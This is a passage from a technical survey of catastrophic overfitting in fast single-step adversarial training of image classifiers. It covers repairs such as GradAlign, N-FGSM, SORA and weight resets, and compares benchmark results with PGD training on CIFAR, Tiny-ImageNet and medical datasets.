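$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, five eighths of the pixel changes reach the limit of 8 brightness steps, and the rest are spread evenly between 2 and 8, with a mean square of 28. The overall mean square is

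$$\tfrac58\times64+\tfrac38\times28=50.5,$$

so a typical pixel value changes by √50.5, or about 7.1 brightness steps. Plain FGSM changes each one by 8. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the random start reduces it by about a fifth. A step of 2ε moves every value to the limit and gives no such reduction, and the networks that Wong and colleagues trained with this step did collapse.

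If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, the shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. Since all three used early stopping, the experiment shows that the shorter step trains a network about as robust as the random start does before any collapse, but not that it prevents collapse.

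Without early stopping, plain FGSM training works up to ε = 6/255. Adding a random start extends this only to 9/255, and training collapses at 10/255. Early stopping recovers only part of the lost robustness, giving 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapse, though at larger radii than plain FGSM.

### A single filter can cause it

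Collapse can also occur in shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained with FGSM at ε = 10/255. One of the filters became a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours.

A standard Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. In a smooth part of a photograph, the result is close to zero. If each pixel value carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the output is σ√20, or about 4.5σ. Averaging the same five values instead gives noise of about 0.45σ, a tenth as much.

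In the collapsed network, the filter's output was mostly negative on clean images, so ReLU set most of it to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive. This changed which parts of the network were active, and therefore the direction of the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

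### GradAlign

The obvious repair is to keep the gradients aligned. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds the following penalty to FGSM training:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\eta\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\,\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

GradAlign's penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, whereas CURE also penalises differences in their size. Unlike LLR, GradAlign does not search for the worst point, but it requires double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than FGSM training.

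In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, GradAlign prevented collapse at every radius up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. It also prevented collapse in a 200-epoch run, although robust accuracy fell slightly in runs longer than 30 epochs. Robust overfitting, which causes this slow decline, therefore seems to be a separate problem from collapse.

In a later test at 16/255, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs and ended with no robust accuracy. They used a slightly different network and may have used a different schedule or penalty weight, so this result and the earlier one can both be right. If so, GradAlign's protection depends on its settings.

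On ImageNet, collapse may not occur at the usual radii. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this compute-heavy experiment with other random seeds, so the result may be due to chance.

### More noise and no clipping

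N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), costs no more than training with a random start. It treats the noise as data augmentation. In ordinary adversarial training the attack starts from the augmented image, so here it should start from the noisy one, and nothing should pull the result back towards the clean image. The change is

$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform between}\ -k\epsilon\ \text{and}\ k\epsilon.$$

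Wong and colleagues add random noise and the FGSM step, then clip the sum back to the ε ball. When the noise is strong, clipping can undo much of the FGSM step, and at 8/255 clipping clearly lowered robust accuracy.

N-FGSM trains on longer perturbations than plain FGSM yet collapses less readily, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse depends on length alone. If the step is the full ε and the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the mean square of a pixel change is ε²(1 + k²/3). With k = 2, a typical change is about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Shortening the perturbation is therefore only one way to delay collapse.

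### Matching the clean and adversarial outputs

Other repairs penalise the distance between the network's outputs for clean and altered images, as logit pairing and TRADES do. GAT (guided adversarial training) penalises the Euclidean distance. NuAT puts the output differences for a whole batch into a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, derived a penalty of this kind from the adversarial loss itself. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the logits of the clean and altered images, $p$ the probabilities for the clean image, and $y$ the label as a list of zeros and a one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them is at most ½. Therefore

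$$L(z')\le L(z)+(z'-z)\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac14\lVert z'-z\rVert_2^2.$$

You and Lee train on the right-hand side instead of the loss on the left. This requires no double backpropagation because the gradient with respect to the logits is $p-y$.

A two-class example shows why this could prevent collapse. Suppose the clean logits are (2, 0) and the first class is correct. In a collapsed network, the FGSM image might have logits (6, 0), so the attack has made the network more confident in the correct class. The ordinary adversarial loss is then only 0.002, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The upper bound is 3.65, because the logits have changed so much. Output matching therefore penalises a network whose output changes sharply under attack, even when the change favours the correct class.

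The extra time goes mainly to a forward pass on the clean images. Pan measured 1.05 hours for a method with this third pass, 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass single-step methods, and about two hours for PGD training.

Pan also includes LIET (2025), which he developed with three colleagues, among these methods. The phrase "label information elimination" in its title suggests that it tries to remove the information about the true label that an attack can add to an image. LIET reached 49.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, close to NuAT's 50.10%.

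### Changing the norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, started from the observation that single-step training collapses under l-infinity limits but stays stable under l2 limits. They therefore use a norm in between. If the attacker's limit is on the lp norm, the best single step for a linear loss with gradient $g$ is

$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

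With p = 2, each pixel value moves in proportion to its gradient. As p grows, the formula approaches FGSM, which moves every value by the same amount. If one pixel's gradient is a hundredth of another's, it moves a hundredth as far with p = 2, about a fifth as far with p = 4, and about 86% as far with p = 32.

In their experiments with a fixed norm, values of p from 32 upwards delayed collapse but did not rule it out, while low values prevented it at the cost of robustness to l-infinity attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore adjust p to the gradient. They measure how many pixel values effectively contribute to it with a participation ratio:

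$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2.$$

The gradient's participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}_1$ equals the number of pixel values $d$ if all the gradient's entries have the same size, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. When a few pixels dominate the gradient, FGSM still moves all the others by the full ε, so its step points in a very different direction from the gradient. The adaptive method then uses a lower p. If $d_e$ is the effective number of pixel values, a rough guide is to choose p so that $d^{1/2-1/p}$ is about $\sqrt{d_e}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $d_e=300$, this gives p of about 7.

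The method sets p from the gradient that FGSM already computes and adds no noise or penalty. But it also shortens the perturbation. At the same ε on CIFAR-10, a perturbation with p = 32 has at most 78% of the Euclidean length of an FGSM perturbation, a greater reduction than the random start gives. So part of the benefit may come from shorter steps rather than from fitting the norm to the gradient.

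### Attacks that lower the loss

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) looked at individual training images. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the attack step lowers its loss instead of raising it.

A few abnormal examples already existed before the collapse. In a run with a random start at 16/255, their number rose 19-fold in the ninth epoch, when the collapse began, and reached 66 times its earlier level in the tenth. Measured batch by batch, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

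Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network further and the distortion produces more of them. Removing these examples from training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The abnormal examples therefore speed up the collapse, but something else must produce the first ones.

Their repair penalises abnormal examples directly. If $n$ of the $m$ images in a batch are abnormal, the penalty is

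$$\lambda_1\frac nm\Big(\lambda_2\,C+\lambda_3\max(V_{\text{abn}}-V_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

Here $C$ is the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss of the abnormal examples, and each $V$ is the average squared change in the logits during the attack. The penalty can be computed without another backward pass.

*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links the collapse to adversarial examples made from images that the network already misclassifies, and its repair relaxes the labels of those examples.

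### Choosing the step from the curvature

Researchers have also tried to stop the attack from overshooting. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that images with large gradients were more likely to cause collapse, and gave them smaller steps. SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, instead sets the step size according to how quickly the gradient changes.

They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. Its accuracy was low at some sizes, such as 2/255, and high at others, such as 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist steps of certain lengths but not the changes in between. A fixed step can jump over the peak in such a network's loss, as in the earlier example, where the peak lay at 4 brightness steps and FGSM moved 8.

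Along the FGSM direction $v=\operatorname{sign}(g)$, a quadratic loss has its peak where the slope reaches zero. Two gradients are enough to find it. If $g'$ is the gradient at a distance α₀ from the starting point, the best step is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-\dfrac{v\cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}}.$$

In the example, the slope is 0.4 at the start and 0.2 after two brightness steps. The formula gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 steps, which is where the loss peaks. If the slope does not fall, the loss is linear or curves upwards, and SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

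SORA adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients, one for the attack and one while updating the weights. It uses a running average from earlier batches to set the step for the next batch. It gives each pixel value its own random step between 0 and α* and does not clip the result to the ε ball. The similarity between the two gradients also serves as an early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD.

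SORA's advantage is clearest on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, where it reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. N-FGSM reached 1.90% and the abnormal-example penalty 1.89%, both with fixed settings from earlier work. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing clearly worse on other datasets.

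The experiments support the step-size rule better than the emphasis on variety. Removing the rule cut accuracy on PathMNIST under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random choice of steps cut it only to 45.35%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step for nearly all of training, so the adaptive rule had little effect. SORA's success there may instead come from the noise and the lack of clipping, as it does for N-FGSM.

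### A backdoor in the network

In a backdoor attack, someone hides a small trigger pattern in the training data, and the network learns to respond to it instead of the picture. Zhao and colleagues argue that collapse works similarly. FGSM uses the true label to compute each change to an image, so the change can carry information about the label. The network then learns to use this information through a separate internal pathway.

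To test for triggers, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and added a penalty that pushed new changes away from their class's average. In a random-start run at 16/255 with an 18-layer network, this raised final accuracy under PGD-10 from 0.00% to 33.99%. The result is consistent with triggers but does not prove that they cause the collapse, since many unrelated penalties also prevent it. Changes for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trigger is only a weak part of each change.

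The analogy did suggest two repairs. One trains a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch, as defenders do to remove a backdoor. This restored robust training in most versions they tried, but collapse tended to return. The other acts on unusually large weights, which they found in collapsed networks. With $\bar w_l$ as the average absolute weight in layer $l$, the penalty is

$$\sum_l\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+10^{-5}}-10\right)|w-\bar w_l|.$$

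The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight that differs from the average by five times the average, and 148 for one that differs by fifteen times, so the penalty acts almost entirely on outliers. The penalty kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 36.21% under PGD-10 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary l2 penalty on the weights did not prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on images altered to make them useless for training. With changes of 6/255, it raised clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%, which supports the analogy. With changes of 8/255, it reached only 46.57%, while adversarial training reached 86.32%.

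### Weights that drift away

To track the collapse, Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training, along with their running average. Between two of these checkpoints, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network kept 44 to 46% robust accuracy throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$, and measured the network at points along the way:

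$$w(t)=\bar w+t\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along each path, but on the paths to collapsed weights the network lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that the training loss barely changes in this direction, so the weights can drift along it uncorrected.

A 7.5% change in the loss may be larger than it sounds. Pan's training used label smoothing with a factor of 0.4, which gives the true class a target of 0.64 and each other class 0.04. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, and a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 2 is about a sixth of the gap between these two values. The loss is much less sensitive than robust accuracy, but it is not completely flat.

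The repair resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, and in the first epoch of each collapse it was at least 9.6. With the 8-point threshold, one run recovered and finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a 10-point threshold, the same run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch also rescued the run, which shows that the reset itself helps.

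None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs with this rule collapsed, while two of four runs without it did. But the rule triggered a reset in only one run, and one of the seeds that had collapsed without the rule finished safely with it, even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code can change which runs collapse, and that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

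The reset also needs a suitable training method, and Pan used one that matches clean and adversarial logits in two ways. With plain FGSM training, resets gave only 38.34% robust accuracy, about the same as the averaged weights alone, because the average drifted too.

### Which accounts fit together

Most of these accounts describe the same event in different terms. When the loss surface bends, a fixed FGSM step can land beyond the peak, and the resulting example is abnormal if its loss is lower than the original image's. If the network has learned to recognise the FGSM change, that would also explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) compares more than ten single-step methods and also analyses them by how nonlinear the loss becomes around each image.

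The accounts differ on what drives the network into this state. Pan's blind direction explains why training does not correct the drift, but not why the drift begins. In plain FGSM training, random movement cannot be the whole cause, because Pan attributes the failure of resets to a persistent push in one direction. The vicious circle that Lin and colleagues describe supplies such a push, and their experiment supports it, since leaving out the abnormal examples delayed the collapse.

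They also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a small number of outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway, and the one-layer network with its Laplace filter is an extreme case. When Pan restored the layers that had changed most in a deep network to their earlier values, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests that the damage is spread across many layers. Outlying weights could still be responsible if they are spread just as widely, and restoring only those weights would test this.

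Variety in the training examples matters less than Wong and colleagues suggested, since the corner experiment shows that a strong attack works without it. But N-FGSM shows that noise helps a single-step attack, perhaps because the network cannot adapt to one predictable change per image.

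## Single-step and PGD training under equal conditions

Published scores for single-step methods are hard to compare because each research group trains differently. N-FGSM, which adds strong noise and does not clip the result, has an AutoAttack accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet at 8/255 of 12.71% in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, 15.77% in the experiments of Teymourian and colleagues, and 18.79% in the FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao. Most single-step methods differ by less than this six-point range.

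When training conditions are equal, the best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training on the usual small-image datasets and take roughly 40% as long. This result depends on using the right version of PGD training as the baseline, and it does not hold on every dataset.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao rewrote 21 training methods in one code base. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs with each method, using the same learning-rate schedule, batch size, flips, crops and label smoothing. They used no extra or generated images and repeated each run with three random seeds. After every epoch, they measured accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), and they used the network from the highest-scoring epoch in the final tests.

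Pan also co-developed LIET and three other methods in the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful. The code and results are public.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for nine of the methods at 8/255. Each AutoAttack score is followed by its standard deviation over the three runs. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information collected earlier in training.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Time (seconds) |
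|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 42.49 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 48.27 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 53.07 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 52.87 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 55.82 | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 55.97 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 54.63 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
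| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 54.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

LIET and NuAT are more than five points more robust than plain PGD training, but slightly less robust than PGD training with weight averaging. The random start that revived single-step training in 2020 is no longer competitive. GradAlign takes 80% as long as PGD training with weight averaging and scores 2.5 points lower.

The choice of attack matters too. LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

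### Which version of PGD is the fair baseline?

Pan and Yao state that they applied weight averaging to every method. Yet they list PGD training both with and without it, and the two versions differ by 6.16 points. If every method had used averaging, the two should be nearly identical.

The memory figures suggest that the single-step methods used weight averaging and plain PGD did not. PGD runs its attack steps one after another, so it should need about as much memory as FGSM. On CIFAR-10, however, plain PGD peaks at 1.30 GB, while plain FGSM, N-FGSM and averaged PGD all peak at 1.39 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain PGD peaks at 4.47 GB and the other three at 4.56 GB. Averaging requires an extra copy of the network's weights, which would explain the difference. Pan later described plain FGSM's score as rescued by the averaged weights, which supports this reading.

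The lack of averaging may not be the whole explanation. In the AROID augmentation experiments, averaging added only two points to PGD training with flips and crops. Rice, Wong and Kolter obtained 53.1% under PGD-10 from an 18-layer network with early stopping. Plain PGD scored 48.35% in the benchmark, even though choosing the best epoch should work like early stopping. The plain PGD result is therefore unusually weak, and averaged PGD is the fairer baseline.

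In a separate comparison, Teymourian and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a recipe based on Wong and colleagues' work. Ten-step PGD training reached 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM reached 43.96%, a gap of 2.5 points. In the benchmark, plain PGD trails N-FGSM by 3.4 points, but averaged PGD leads it by 2.7. Both comparisons therefore put PGD ahead by a similar margin when the methods are treated equally.

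### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The near-tie between averaged PGD and the best single-step methods also holds on the two harder datasets, though not for the same methods:

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, clean (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 49.00 | 21.42 | 43.91 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22 | 24.86 | 47.50 | 18.79 |
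| FGSM-PGI | 56.61 | 26.29 | 47.89 | 19.55 |
| LIET | 50.47 | 26.64 | 44.80 | 19.88 |
| NuAT | 52.63 | 14.41 | 26.63 | 10.20 |
| PGD | 59.11 | 21.44 | 51.37 | 17.04 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 57.62 | 26.90 | 48.07 | 19.77 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET's lead of 0.11 points over averaged PGD is within the variation between runs. LIET also gives up clean accuracy to reach these scores, with a loss of 7.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is a closer match overall. It trails averaged PGD by 0.2 to 0.6 points under AutoAttack on all three datasets, and on the two harder ones its clean accuracy is at most about a point lower. (Pan's later weight-reset method passed averaged PGD on both, with 27.15% and 20.47%, after he had adjusted its penalties for each dataset.)

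Pan and Yao write that the ranking of methods stays broadly the same across datasets, but there are large exceptions. NuAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO all score within two points of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10, but they score between 10% and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet, far below even plain PGD. A good CIFAR-10 result is therefore not enough to choose a single-step method for another dataset.

Tuning can also use up the time a fast method saves. One run of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 takes as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM, so trying four settings of N-FGSM takes longer than running averaged PGD once. Teymourian and colleagues use this argument to support methods that work with fixed settings.

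### Collapses that the final scores hide

Keeping the network with the best validation score is sensible, but it hides catastrophic overfitting. If a run collapses in epoch 20 of 100, Pan and Yao's procedure keeps a network from before the collapse. The results then show mediocre robust accuracy, even though the final weights have almost none.

Pan retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's settings, and it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three seeds. Its score of 37.28% has a standard deviation of only 0.30, probably because the runs all failed at about the same time. A small variance therefore does not prove that training was stable.

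Weight averaging hides further collapses because the average changes slowly. Pan looked for sudden collapses in the benchmark's published training curves and found 11 on CIFAR-10. The averaged weights collapsed in only four of these runs, 6 to 24 epochs later. He found nine on CIFAR-100, and the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine cases.

A large variance across seeds usually means that some runs failed and others did not. The mean and standard deviation for FGSM with a random start are consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%, about the same as plain FGSM. For anyone who trains a single network, the chance of a failed run matters more than the mean.

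Selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed, if PGD-10 is too weak to detect the failure. The results for ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity in the loss, show this. Its mean CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the mean was 50.74% and the standard deviation only 3.46. With three runs, these figures mean that none scored below 45%, so at least one network scored well under PGD-10 after losing most of its robustness.

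Pan saw the same failure in his own method when he trained it without weight resets. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images stayed at 59.2%, while test accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. He suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the network never trained on those images, and the validation attack was shorter than the test attacks, so gradient masking alone may explain the gap. The network's clean accuracy of 92.6% was another warning sign, as it was about 13 points higher than that of his networks that did not collapse.

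Running a gradient-free attack on some of the validation images would catch many of these cases. Reporting results from the final epoch as well as the best one, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* does, reveals both collapses after the best epoch and slower declines in multi-step training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the multi-step method MART's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 15.53% at its best epoch to 9.26% at its last.

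### Why NuAT fails on the harder datasets

NuAT penalises the nuclear norm of the differences between clean and adversarial logits in a batch. Pan used a similar penalty in his own method and varied its strength. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.15% at a strength of 1.25, 25.45% at 2.0, and 11.20% at 4.0, the value he used for CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 7.80% at 4.0. The penalty is therefore useful on CIFAR-100, but the strength that suits CIFAR-10 is much too high there.

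The number of classes may explain the difference. A matrix whose squared entries sum to $F^2$ can have a nuclear norm as large as $\sqrt r\,F$, where $r$ is its smaller dimension. For a batch of 128 images, $r$ is 10 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100. For logit differences of the same overall size, the largest possible penalty is therefore $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large on CIFAR-100. Pan's preferred strengths of 4.0 and 1.25 also differ by a factor of 3.2, but he found them through small searches, so the match could be a coincidence.

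NuAT also seems to fail differently on the two datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, its clean accuracy is only 26.63%, so the penalty probably keeps the network from learning the classes. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy drops from 21.63% under PGD-50 to 14.41% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking.

NuAT's settings evidently need adjusting for the network as well as the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues obtained a stable 22.13% from NuAT on CIFAR-100 with one 18-layer network, slightly more than from N-FGSM. On the easier CIFAR-10, NuAT reached only 7.13% with a 28-layer wide residual network.

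### Other datasets and larger radii

The gap between single-step and PGD training can be much wider outside the benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues also used two sets of small medical images, PathMNIST and TissueMNIST. These are their AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 for an 18-layer residual network:

| Dataset | N-FGSM (%) | SORA (%) | PGD, 2 steps (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.96 | 43.97 | 42.24 | 46.46 |
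| CIFAR-100 | 21.81 | 21.70 | 20.65 | 22.93 |
| TissueMNIST | 48.40 | 47.36 | 47.15 | 48.66 |
| PathMNIST | 9.15 | 38.94 | 42.36 | 48.41 |

On TissueMNIST, N-FGSM practically matches ten-step PGD. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM fails, and SORA, which adapts its step size, is 9.5 points behind ten-step PGD. With a slightly different 18-layer network, SORA's gap on PathMNIST is 15 points. However, SORA has higher clean accuracy there, at 84.0% compared with 76.6% for ten-step PGD.

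Two-step PGD is less robust than N-FGSM on both CIFAR datasets, although it needs 50% more passes. On PathMNIST, it is more robust than both single-step methods. An additional step therefore seems most useful where the loss surface easily becomes curved and a single step tends to overshoot. Teymourian and colleagues say that multi-step training may suit users for whom computation is not a major concern.

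The benchmark covers only one radius, and single-step and PGD training may not perform as similarly at larger ones. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 experiments, ten-step PGD's lead over single-step training with early stopping grew from 4.9 points at 8/255 to 8.4 at 16/255. Newer fixes prevent collapse at 16/255 in some tests, but a model that avoids collapse can still be less robust than one trained with PGD.

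### ImageNet and vision transformers

Evidence for larger photographs comes mostly from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* compares its single-step method, ETA, with two multi-step methods, MART and the stronger LAS-AWP. Under PGD-50 at 8/255, ETA kept 39.86% accuracy, more than MART (37.96%) but less than LAS-AWP (40.18%). Under the CW attack, both multi-step methods did better than ETA, with 35.12% and 35.46% compared with 33.72%. On Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack, the ranking was the same as under PGD-50, with ETA 1.7 points above MART and 1.0 below LAS-AWP.

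The evidence on the full ImageNet is older and indirect. Wong and colleagues' comparison with free training suggests that single-step training produces less robust models there than even two-step PGD.

Memory use can also rule out some single-step methods at this scale. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB, four times as much as N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues could not run another method on that dataset because the method's memory use grows with the number of training images. Storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value in ImageNet's training set would take about 770 GB at the usual image size.

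Vision transformers may be less prone to collapse. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a small transformer on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as two-step PGD (22.21%). The gradients before and after the attack step stayed almost parallel throughout training, whereas in residual networks their similarity could fall to about 0.7.

However, these transformers were poor classifiers. The one trained with plain FGSM had a clean accuracy of 38.04%, and the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 transformers in the AROID experiments were more than twice as robust. A network that fits its training images this badly may be unable to develop a loss surface curved enough for collapse. The transformers did collapse on PathMNIST, where plain FGSM training gave 82.40% accuracy under FGSM but 8.02% under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 25.74% and two-step PGD 43.09%.

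Weak attacks can also reduce computation without entirely replacing strong ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which Zhao and colleagues list in their survey, uses weaker attacks for pretraining and stronger ones for a shorter final stage. If nine tenths of the weight updates use one attack step and the rest use three, the average update takes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 passes through the network, compared with 8 if every update used three steps. The final stage can correct some of the weaknesses left by the single-step phase, which therefore does not have to match PGD by itself.
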